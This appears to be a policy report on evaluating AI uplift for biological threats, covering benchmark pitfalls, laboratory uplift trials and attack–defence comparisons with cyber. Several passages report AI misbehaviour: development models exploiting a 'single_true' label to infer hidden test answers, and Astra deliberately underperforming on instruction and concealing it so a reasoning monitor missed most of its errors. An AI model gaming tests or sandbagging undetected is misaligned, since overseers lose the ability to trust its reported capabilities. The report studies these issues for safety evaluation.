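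Anthropic bases much of this assessment on exercises with experts, which are slow and hard to repeat for every release. MCNAIR listed this dependence among its concerns in an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1. The newest automated test that MCNAIR knew of for the upper threshold dated from May 2026, three months before Mythos 5.1 came out.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) groups biology with chemical, radiological and nuclear information. The outside results on biology in Astra's system card come from SecureBio. UK AISI also tested Astra, but its section of the card covers whether people can monitor the model's reasoning.

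### Refusals

A model that refuses a question might or might not have been able to answer it correctly. Testers can count the refusal as wrong, count it as right or leave the question out, and their choice can change the apparent trend in scores.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. The old model answers all of them and gets 50 right. The new model would get 60 right if it answered everything, but its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. It refuses 30 questions, including 15 that it could have answered correctly, and gets 45 of the other 70 right.

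| Way of scoring | Old model | New model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals counted as wrong | 50% | 45% | down 5 points |
| Refused questions left out | 50% | 64% | up 14 points |
| Refusals counted as right | 50% | 75% | up 25 points |
| True ability | 50% | 60% | up 10 points |

An official who saw only the first line would conclude that the new model was slightly less capable. But the third line could also mislead. If the new model were no better than the old one and refused 30 questions at random, it would get about 35 right, and counting refusals as right would raise its score to 65%, an apparent jump of 15 points. OpenAI thinks something like this happened with Astra, and attributes the very large rises in some of the model's adjusted scores mostly to safety training.

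Leaving out refused questions is a compromise that works badly when a model refuses a lot. Anthropic's Opus 4 had one of the highest scores on SecureBio's test about pathogens of concern, but the score covered only the questions it answered, which were less than 10% of the test.

A better solution is to test a version of the model without refusal training. For a closed model, only the developer can supply this version, and OpenAI gave SecureBio one each for Sol and Astra. On the screening task in June, the normal version of Sol refused, while the version without refusals set a new high score. A government that tested only the public version would have learned nothing about that ability.

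Refusals also need to be tested separately, because they partly determine what the public can do with a model. SecureBio's BioTIER has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Fixing such a weakness would probably lower a model's raw benchmark scores, even though its underlying ability would be the same.

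### Tests that reach their ceiling

Once a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can no longer measure further improvement. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests of practical knowledge for this reason. Scores that level off near the maximum may be mistaken for a pause in progress.

A comparison with experts can stop showing improvement well before models reach a test's maximum score. On the VCT, Astra still misses about two questions in five, so scores can still rise. But GPT-5.5 had already outscored every expert, so the comparison can't show further gains. The next step is unclear, and SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* names measuring AI that exceeds all human experts as an urgent and neglected problem. Experts write the questions and answer keys, and they may eventually mark a model wrong when the mistake is their own.

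### Questions seen in training, and secret questions

If a benchmark's questions have been on the internet, a model may have learned the answers during training. Its score then reflects memory more than skill. OpenAI tries to avoid this by using unpublished questions from its partners and unreleased laboratory data.

Secrecy also keeps sensitive questions away from people who might misuse them, but it prevents outsiders from checking the questions' quality. OpenAI found a flaw in one of its private tests, which required a model to identify the proteins that would bind to a target. Each set of five candidates contained exactly one that would bind, a fact meant to be hidden from the model. Some development versions inferred it from a label in the test's software that included the words "single_true". OpenAI found the flaw by reading records of the models' work, which outsiders did not have,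 and has now retired the test. Governments that keep their benchmarks classified will need independent reviewers with clearance to find similar mistakes.

### Too little effort to get the best performance

A benchmark score is a lower limit on what a model can do. Someone with better prompts, more time or additional software might get more from the same model, and a determined attacker could spend months trying. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. In that week it ran its automated tests, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in total talking to the models. Some of GPT-5.5's failures on agent tasks came from small errors that a user could easily fix, such as badly indented code.

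Developers can reduce the problem by testing under favourable conditions. OpenAI runs its capability tests at the highest reasoning setting, which gives a model the most time to think. Results still depend on the model version and the test set-up. SecureBio's April report scored a pre-release GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on World-Class Bio, but its June comparison with Sol implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. That gap of about six points for nominally the same model is as large as the whole VCT gain from GPT-5.5 to Astra.

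A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that secretly tried to do badly. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can underperform deliberately but gives no evidence that its published biology scores are false. Still, a low score from a very capable model is now weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

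### Different tests at different companies

Companies often report different tests, or different parts of the same one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the VCT questions that need no images. It puts these at 107 of the benchmark's 279 questions, while SecureBio and OpenAI use a total of 322. xAI reports other biology tests for Grok 4.6, including one on biosecurity and monitoring work in which the model ranked below Anthropic's Opus 5 and above GPT-5.6 Sol.

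One model can have several scores on the same test. Astra's VCT result is 55.8%, 57.8% or 63.1%, depending on who ran the test and how they treated refusals. If a government compared the lowest of these with a competitor's highest score, it might mistake a difference in method for a jump in capability. SecureBio's call for standard tests with fixed settings therefore seems right, and such tests would cost little compared with the other preparations governments need to make. The main difficulty is that a standard test becomes less useful over time, so testers need to run the old and new versions side by side for a while to keep track of the trend.

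### Why hacking is easier to measure

In computer security, testers can let a model attack a practice system and see whether the attack works. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark that OpenAI uses, which contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. An automatic grader checks how far each attack gets, up to full control of the program.

Cyber tests have problems too, because a model can use flaws it remembers from training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used an old one it remembered instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra also did much better than Sol on this version, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results are hard to explain as memorisation.

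Direct tests also produce results quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances and that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests had confirmed it by September 1.

In hacking, the test and the harmful act are almost the same thing. The equivalent test in biology would be to make a dangerous pathogen on a model's advice and see whether it worked, which no responsible tester would do. Predicting unpublished laboratory results is probably the best substitute so far. The correct answers come from real experiments, and a computer can mark the model's predictions within minutes. But testers still have to argue that a model that makes good predictions about harmless experiments could also help design something harmful.

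### A step or a slope

So far, the public biology scores appear to have risen gradually. The best VCT score in the table rose from 44% in April 2025 to 57.8% in September 2026, less than one point a month. That period includes the release of Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Astra is an even clearer case of a jump in another capability without one in biology, because OpenAI raised its hacking assessment to the highest level with that release and left its biology assessment unchanged.

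Steady gains on question-and-answer tests could still produce a sudden jump in what people can do. Suppose a task has ten stages. An agent that gets each stage right 80% of the time finishes the whole task in about 11% of attempts. At 90% per stage it finishes 35%, and at 95% it finishes 60%. Steady improvement at each stage can, within a release or two, turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

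SecureBio's results for Astra show small signs of this. Astra was the first model to produce usable protein designs within one task's time and computing limits. On a harder version of the screening task, its average was almost the same as Sol's (0.728 against 0.726), but one of its answers was the first from any model to earn full marks. SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would be practical. Still, a government that watched only the averages would have missed that answer, and someone who wants to do harm needs only one good answer, provided they can recognise it.

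Mowshowitz expects that a new model will eventually be a step change, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's current exercises will catch it in advance. He warns that each release looks like a modest improvement on the last, so no single result seems to justify a response. Officials can partly guard against this by comparing each new model with one from a year or two earlier as well as with its immediate predecessor. They should also keep a list of tasks no model has yet completed, because a first success on one of them may give an earlier warning than any change in the average score.

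## Trials of whether AI makes people more capable in the laboratory

A benchmark score shows what a model can do by itself. To find out whether people can do more with the model's help, researchers run uplift trials. They randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. People who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined than people who don't. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally able at the start, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the AI. In careful trials, the graders don't know who had access to AI, and the researchers register their main measure of success beforehand so that they can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards.

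In some trials, participants write a plan or solve problems on a computer, while in others they work in a real laboratory on a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. AI has often helped people with the written and computer tasks, but in the one large laboratory trial it did not measurably change how many people finished the work.

The early studies involved no laboratory work and are now mainly of historical interest. In a classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens for students within an hour, but the exercise had no comparison group without chatbots. Chan and colleagues summarise two later controlled studies, both of which used models from 2023. In a test of 100 people, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, which may have been chance. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and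 without AI.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Active Site, a US non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type that gene therapies use.

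The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could not ask anyone for help. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The models initially included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

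In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying them by about 2.6.

AI did seem to help people with some of the work. In the AI group 69% succeeded in growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers split the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Those 21 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical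 task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

Many participants got less out of the models than they could have. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less confident in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

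The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

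A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States pointed the other way. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten staff members with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a three-day task. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI had made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts also stepped in when volunteers got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The pilot was more useful for the researchers' observations of the volunteers at work. For instance, an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly told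 volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

### How many people a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% and accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none. Suppose that 6% of novices succeed unaided, about the rate in Active Site's internet group, and that AI doubles this to 12%. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

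$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with AI, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.06 and 0.12, the fraction comes to 45 and *n* to about 350, so the trial needs some 700 people in all. Smaller effects need far more:

| Success unaided | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
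|---|---|---|
| 6% | 7% | about 9,500 |
| 6% | 9% | about 1,200 |
| 6% | 12% | about 350 |
| 6% | 18% | about 110 |
| 6% | 30% | about 36 |

Active Site recruited about 75 people per group because it expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, a difference that groups of that size would probably have revealed. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. When success is this rare, doubling the odds is close to doubling the rate. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect but poor evidence against a doubling.

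When a small trial finds "no significant effect", officials should ask how large an effect it could have detected. They could also read too much into a significant result from a small trial, which probably exaggerates the size of the effect because only an unusually large difference could have reached statistical significance.

### Trials on screen and on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect with much the same generation of models as Active Site used. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, entirely on computers, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI.

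This study's headline figure of 4.16 times greater accuracy for novices with AI is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, roughly three and a half times the original rate. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for experts.

The study's short-question results are limited because they come from ten people without a science background, who alternated between working with and without AI instead of switching at random. On a long virology task, the AI group did no better than the others (0.53 against 0.58). Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed AI's advantage in finding it. On most of the tests, the models alone also scored higher than the novices who used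 them.

Amazon's larger trial of written plans found no clear uplift in biology. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 people with limited scientific training, 139 of them for biology. (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The biology participants planned an attack by a fictional lone attacker with $7,500, using either a search engine or an unreleased model. Some first planned without AI and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded all the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

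Amazon counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people started with AI and when they used it to revise a plan. Only the radiological plans met all three criteria. These criteria make false alarms unlikely, but a government more worried about missing a real danger would probably want looser ones.

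Anthropic has mostly tested people with more training. In a trial described in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete plan for producing a difficult but already published virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 mistakes, any one of which would have ruined the attempt. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these mistakes, and the 10 using the older Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet.

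Even the best plan had two fatal mistakes. It would fail as surely as a plan with seven, so the improvement would matter to an attacker only if they could find and fix the remaining mistakes. Results from groups of ten can also be noisy. In an earlier round, people using Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged only 5.6 mistakes, fewer than people using its successor. This may be partly because they had four days to use their 16 hours, one more than the later groups.

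In June, Anthropic described an exercise with Mythos 5 on a beneficial problem, protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with a specialist in using AI. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with an expert in plant disease. The teams finished in 16 hours what graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the plant-disease experts came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose. Both rounds suggest that AI narrows the gap between generalists and specialists. But no team in either round worked without AI, so the time saved is an educated guess.

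### Why results age

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February. By December 2026 the models used in the trial were well over a year old, and newer ones did clearly better on virology questions. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. A team of four had spent more than a year setting up the trial.

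The trial cost $1.9 million in total, which is little compared with what AI companies spend, and the author thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. METR proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months and using benchmarks to test each release in between. This schedule is sensible when the developer can still tighten safeguards after a trial, but if a trial found that an already released open-weight model was dangerous, it would be too late to do so.

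The published trials of 2026 models so far seem to be planning exercises. In April, Anthropic said it was supporting longer studies of laboratory skill. The forecasters' median guess was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the Active Site trial were repeated with 2026 models. If they are right, and 6% of unaided novices still succeed, no affordable trial would detect the difference.

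### Whether novices are the right people to test

The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told Wiblin that research has concentrated on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful. He expects AI to help people with intermediate skills most, because a complete beginner may fail however good the advice is and a leading expert may not need any.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that AI triples everyone's odds of success at some difficult task:

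| Person | Success unaided | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| Partly trained biologist | 40% | 67% | 27 points |
| Expert | 97% | 99% | 2 points |

The same help is also much easier to detect among partly trained people. By the formula above, a trial would need about 50 of them in each group, compared with about 800 beginners. A laboratory trial with biology graduates could therefore be smaller yet more informative. It would be harder to organise, though, because trained people are harder to recruit and it is harder to design a suitable task for them.

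Beginners matter because there are so many of them. Nobody knows the ratio of beginners to partly trained biologists among people with the motive to attack, but with these numbers, if it were at least 14 to 1, AI would add more successful attempts among the beginners than among the biologists.

### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

Trials use harmless tasks, and the results may not carry over to harmful ones. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants practised the stages separately without having to join them into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and complete all the stages in sequence, without attracting attention. Someone who completed the core tasks in the trial would still be a long way from causing an outbreak.

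In other respects an attacker would face fewer constraints. Participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study between sessions. An attacker could spend a year on the project, bring in a friend who knows some biology and learn to use the models properly.

The trial also covered only laboratory work, which may be one of the stages where AI helps least. In Anthropic's June exercise, teams of non-experts reported that AI helped them least with production and obtaining materials, and most with the final stage of an attack. These were the teams' own impressions, and all of their plans had critical gaps.

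The forecasters seem to have allowed for the differences between the trial and a real attack. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would only about double their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

### Is hands-on skill still a barrier?

Sceptics see the Active Site result as confirming what many biologists have long said, that laboratory work is a craft people can't learn from a chatbot. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about failed experiments, yet novices who could consult it in every laboratory session for eight weeks were no more likely to finish the work. Sceptics can also point out that most forecasters, especially virologists, had expected AI to help more than it did. The METR author, who helped run the trial and takes the risk seriously, agrees that the result indicates mid-2025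 models are less dangerous than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

Details of the trial complicate this reading. Growing cells was supposed to depend most on manual skill and visual judgement, yet 55% of the internet group taught themselves to do it. Far fewer people assembled the DNA, a task that required them to work out which pieces and materials to use, and the models often gave them wrong answers. The problem there looks more like bad information than poor manual skill, and better models could fix it. However, so many beginners struggled to measure small amounts of liquid accurately that on the second day the organisers relaxed the requirement for moving on to the next tasks.

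Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people may call this knowledge "tacit" only because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. A model can hold them all without that experience. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that the barrier is overstated and that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known human virus. But benchmarks already measure whether guidance is accurate, and the Active Site trial was designed to test whether people can act on it.

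Machines may also take over some manual laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a two-armed robot controlled by AI models, which grew cells about as well as people do by hand. UK AISI reported in 2025 that models with search and coding tools could increasingly automate parts of laboratory work, including planning. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made one standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. None of these results shows what an untrained person could do with such tools, and few untrained people have access to a robot like BioMARS.

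Repeating the Active Site trial with 2026 models would help settle the argument. If bad information was the main obstacle, many more people should complete the DNA task. If they still fail it despite correct advice, the sceptics will have much better evidence than they have now.

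## How attack and defence compare in biology and in cyber

Even if AI gives only a few more people the ability to attack, the danger could be great if one success does enormous, irreversible damage. SecureBio thinks biology is like this, calling biological risks "by their very nature self-replicating, offense-dominant", but that is true of only some biological threats.

### What "offence-dominant" means

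A field is offence-dominant if causing harm takes fewer resources than preventing or repairing it. Breaking windows is an everyday example, because a stone is free but a new pane costs money. Most windows stay intact because few people want to break them, so offence dominance alone is not enough to predict how many attacks will occur.

An attacker's costs include failed attempts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt to start a pandemic costs $100,000 and that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Each success then costs $100 million on average. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), from the international vaccine-funding coalition CEPI, cites an estimate that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $28 trillion by 2025, or 280,000 times the attacker's cost in this example. Repairing the damage from a pandemic clearly costs more than causing one. Prevention might be far cheaper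 than repair, and most of the disagreement is about how well prevention can work.

The balance also depends on how much each side has already invested. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, measure it by dividing the defender's spending, $D$, by the smallest amount an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success:

$$R = \frac{D}{A_{\min}}$$

If a defender has spent $3 million and an attacker needs $1 million to get through, *R* is 3. A higher value means an easier attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, whereas earlier writers usually treated it as fixed for a given kind of weapon.

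Their model of hacking starts with a program that contains *N* unknown flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes *D* of them, also at random. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

$$S = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker to use |
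|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, because few flaws are left to fix. Better AI has much the same effect as more spending, so it could make software less safe for a while and then much safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where large armies fill the gaps that small ones leave in the line.

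The pattern holds only if the defender can eventually cover every point of attack. Missile defence probably doesn't meet this condition, because a ship can fire only so many interceptors before they interfere with each other.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. Whether their pattern applies to these attacks seems to depend on the type of defence. A defender who needs a separate vaccine for every possible pathogen will never finish, because evolution and human design can keep producing new ones. But pathogens enter the body by only a few routes, such as air, food, water and touch, so defences that block those routes could in principle protect against nearly all of them.

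### The cost of a week's delay

Suppose that the number of infections doubles every *d* days. After *t* days it has doubled *t/d* times, so an outbreak that began with $I_0$ infections has reached

$$I(t) = I_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

If infections double every 7 days, they double about 14.3 times in 100 days, which multiplies the total about 20,000-fold. An outbreak of 100 infections would grow to about 2 million. A government that stopped it a week earlier would hold the total to about 1 million.

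The result is extremely sensitive to the doubling time, which officials know only roughly at the start of an outbreak:

| Doubling time | Infections after 100 days, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| 14 days | about 14,000 |
| 10 days | about 100,000 |
| 7 days | about 2 million |
| 5 days | about 105 million |
| 3 days | about 1 trillion |

The last row is impossible, since there are only about 8 billion people. The formula stops holding once many people are immune or already ill, because each new patient then meets fewer people who can still catch the disease. It is also unreliable at the start, when many outbreaks die out by chance after a few cases.

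The assumption that infections double at a constant rate can also fail partway through an epidemic, because people change their behaviour. According to the medical magazine Proto (2022), COVID-19 had infected about 2.3 million people worldwide after 100 days and 75 million by the first vaccine approval in December 2020. That is roughly a 33-fold rise in 226 days, or one doubling every 45 days on average. If infections had kept doubling weekly after day 100, the virus would have reached everyone on Earth within 12 weeks. Official counts missed many infections, so the 45-day figure is rough, but growth had clearly slowed long before a vaccine arrived.

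The estimate that acting a week earlier halves the total assumes that the government's measures stop growth completely. If they only lengthen the doubling time from 7 days to 45, acting a week earlier still cuts later totals by about 44%.

### Patches and vaccines

Copying a finished software patch costs almost nothing, and every user can receive it the same day. The slow parts are checking the flaw, writing the patch and getting people to install it.

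Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, showed how slow defenders can be to patch flaws. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that these were candidates. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 as real, 1,094 of them as high or critical, and developers had patched only 97.

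Many of the flaws were in open-source software, which often has few people to maintain it. Resilient Cyber's *The receipts are in* reports that the project had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The average time to a patch was two weeks, but that presumably counts only the flaws already fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

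Users add a further delay. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises data collected from 13,000 organisations before the surge in AI-assisted hacking. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to use.

Vaccines took much longer, even in the fastest vaccine effort in history. The Center for Health Security's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timeline* (2021) gives these dates:

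| Date | Days since the sequence | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | 0 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| March 16, 2020 | 65 | Moderna starts the first human trial |
| December 2, 2020 | 326 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine |
| January 31, 2021 | 386 | Doses given worldwide reach 100 million |
| April 24, 2021 | 469 | Doses given worldwide reach 1 billion |

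Other vaccines took as long as 706 days to reach authorisation. Most of that time was spent testing whether they worked, which Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* identifies as the main bottleneck. Delivery was then very uneven. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimate that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, but the world missed its vaccine coverage targets for the end of 2021.

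CEPI wants to cut the 326 days to 100, and the G7 and G20 governments have endorsed the goal. The plan allows about five weeks to adapt an existing prototype vaccine to the new pathogen, eight weeks to test it in people and one week for emergency approval. Regulators would initially approve the vaccine only for the people at highest risk, on evidence that it produces an immune response, before anyone could show that it prevents disease. The plan requires prototypes for the main virus families, trial networks and factories to be ready before the outbreak. CEPI estimated that the same process would take 250 to 300 days with the methods available in 2022.

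Modellers at Imperial College London calculated that having COVID-19 vaccines within 100 days would have averted 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, according to CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*. But IPPS, the secretariat that tracks progress towards the 100-day target, reported in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (January 2026) that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas" and that investment was falling.

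The 100 days also end with the first authorisation and the start of mass production, when most people would still be waiting for a dose. In the example with weekly doubling, the outbreak would already have reached 2 million infections.

### Early access for biological defenders

Glasswing gave defenders nine weeks with the new technology before the public got it. That is longer than the 43 days a typical organisation needs to install a patch, though many developers needed more time to write their patches. In the COVID-19 timeline, nine weeks would have ended two days before the first human trial began. The 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409 would have covered less than half the time before that trial.

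Early access to AI models also helps defenders in cyber because they can examine the systems an attacker would target. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which seems likely when both use the same AI model. Once the defender has patched a flaw, publishing it does little harm. Biology has no equivalent patch, so a list of weaknesses an attacker might exploit could remain dangerous for years.

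The closest biological equivalent to patching software is probably fixing gaps in DNA synthesis screening, the checks that companies make on orders for custom DNA. Much of this screening is software. Screening companies could use a new model to look for gaps in their own systems and close them before the public gets the model. A few weeks of early access could be enough, and the fixes would also protect against people who use the model later.

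For vaccines, drugs and tests, a short head start matters less than steady access over years. A developer with a better model might improve a prototype vaccine, but would still have to manufacture the vaccine and test it in people. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from August 2026, proposes a standing reserve of companies that the US government could call on for design, computing power and manufacturing in a biological emergency. It would work like the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines commit aircraft for military use in a crisis. Such a reserve is a more promising approach for biology than Glasswing because it puts defenders in place before anyone knows which pathogen they will face.

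A head start also helps only if attackers don't have the same tool. The virus researcher Jason Kaelber doubts that restricting frontier models would hold back biological threats as well as it holds back hacking. He points out in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that chatbots are not the most important AI tools for biological design. Most of the specialised tools are already open-weight, so their developers have no early access to offer.

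### Esvelt's case that medicine will come too late

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who co-founded SecureBio, makes one of the fullest arguments that attack has the advantage. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he accepts that scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome, but he worries about the months of testing, manufacturing and distribution that follow. Scientists in South Africa sequenced the omicron variant of COVID-19 on November 11, 2021. A hundred days later, it had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. A vaccine that met the 100-day goal exactly would have come too late to prevent any of those infections. Esvelt expects a virus released in several airports at once to spread faster still.

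The Omicron example may overstate the problem. By the time it spread, many people had some protection against severe COVID-19, and governments and the public had become less willing to accept strict limits on daily life. People would probably be far more careful about a virus that killed a third of the people it infected.

Public caution is not a complete defence against a pandemic. *Securing civilization against catastrophic pandemics* (2023), by Esvelt, Anjali Gopal and two others, describes two ways a pandemic could bring down a society. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, the disease is so deadly and contagious that essential workers are afraid to go to work, and services collapse. The caution that slows the spread then also adds to the damage. In a "Stealth" pandemic, a virus spreads quickly but, like HIV, takes a long time to cause obvious illness, so most people could catch it before anyone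 had a reason to be careful. These are worst cases, and the paper gives no reason to think they are the most likely results of an attack.

### Poisons that do not spread and programs that do

Many biological weapons do not spread from person to person. Toxins, which are poisons made by living things, harm only the people exposed to them. Anthrax is an infectious disease, but it hardly ever passes between people, so the anthrax letters of 2001 did not start an epidemic. The harm from such weapons depends mainly on how much an attacker makes and how widely they can spread it. Delay still matters because exposed people need treatment quickly, but the number of victims does not keep doubling as it can in an epidemic.

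These weapons are also the ones criminals use. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where participants described small, targeted crimes with biological poisons as somewhat common. They considered these crimes a different kind of problem from attacks meant to kill large numbers of people.

Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, can spread much faster than any biological virus. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm infected some 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw it exploited six months earlier, but many users had not installed it.

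People can usually reverse the damage to a computer, and this separates hacking from biology better than self-replication does. The owner can disconnect the computer, wipe it and restore the files from a backup. Hacking becomes more like biology when it causes physical harm, for example by shutting down a hospital.

### Weapons that can hit their user

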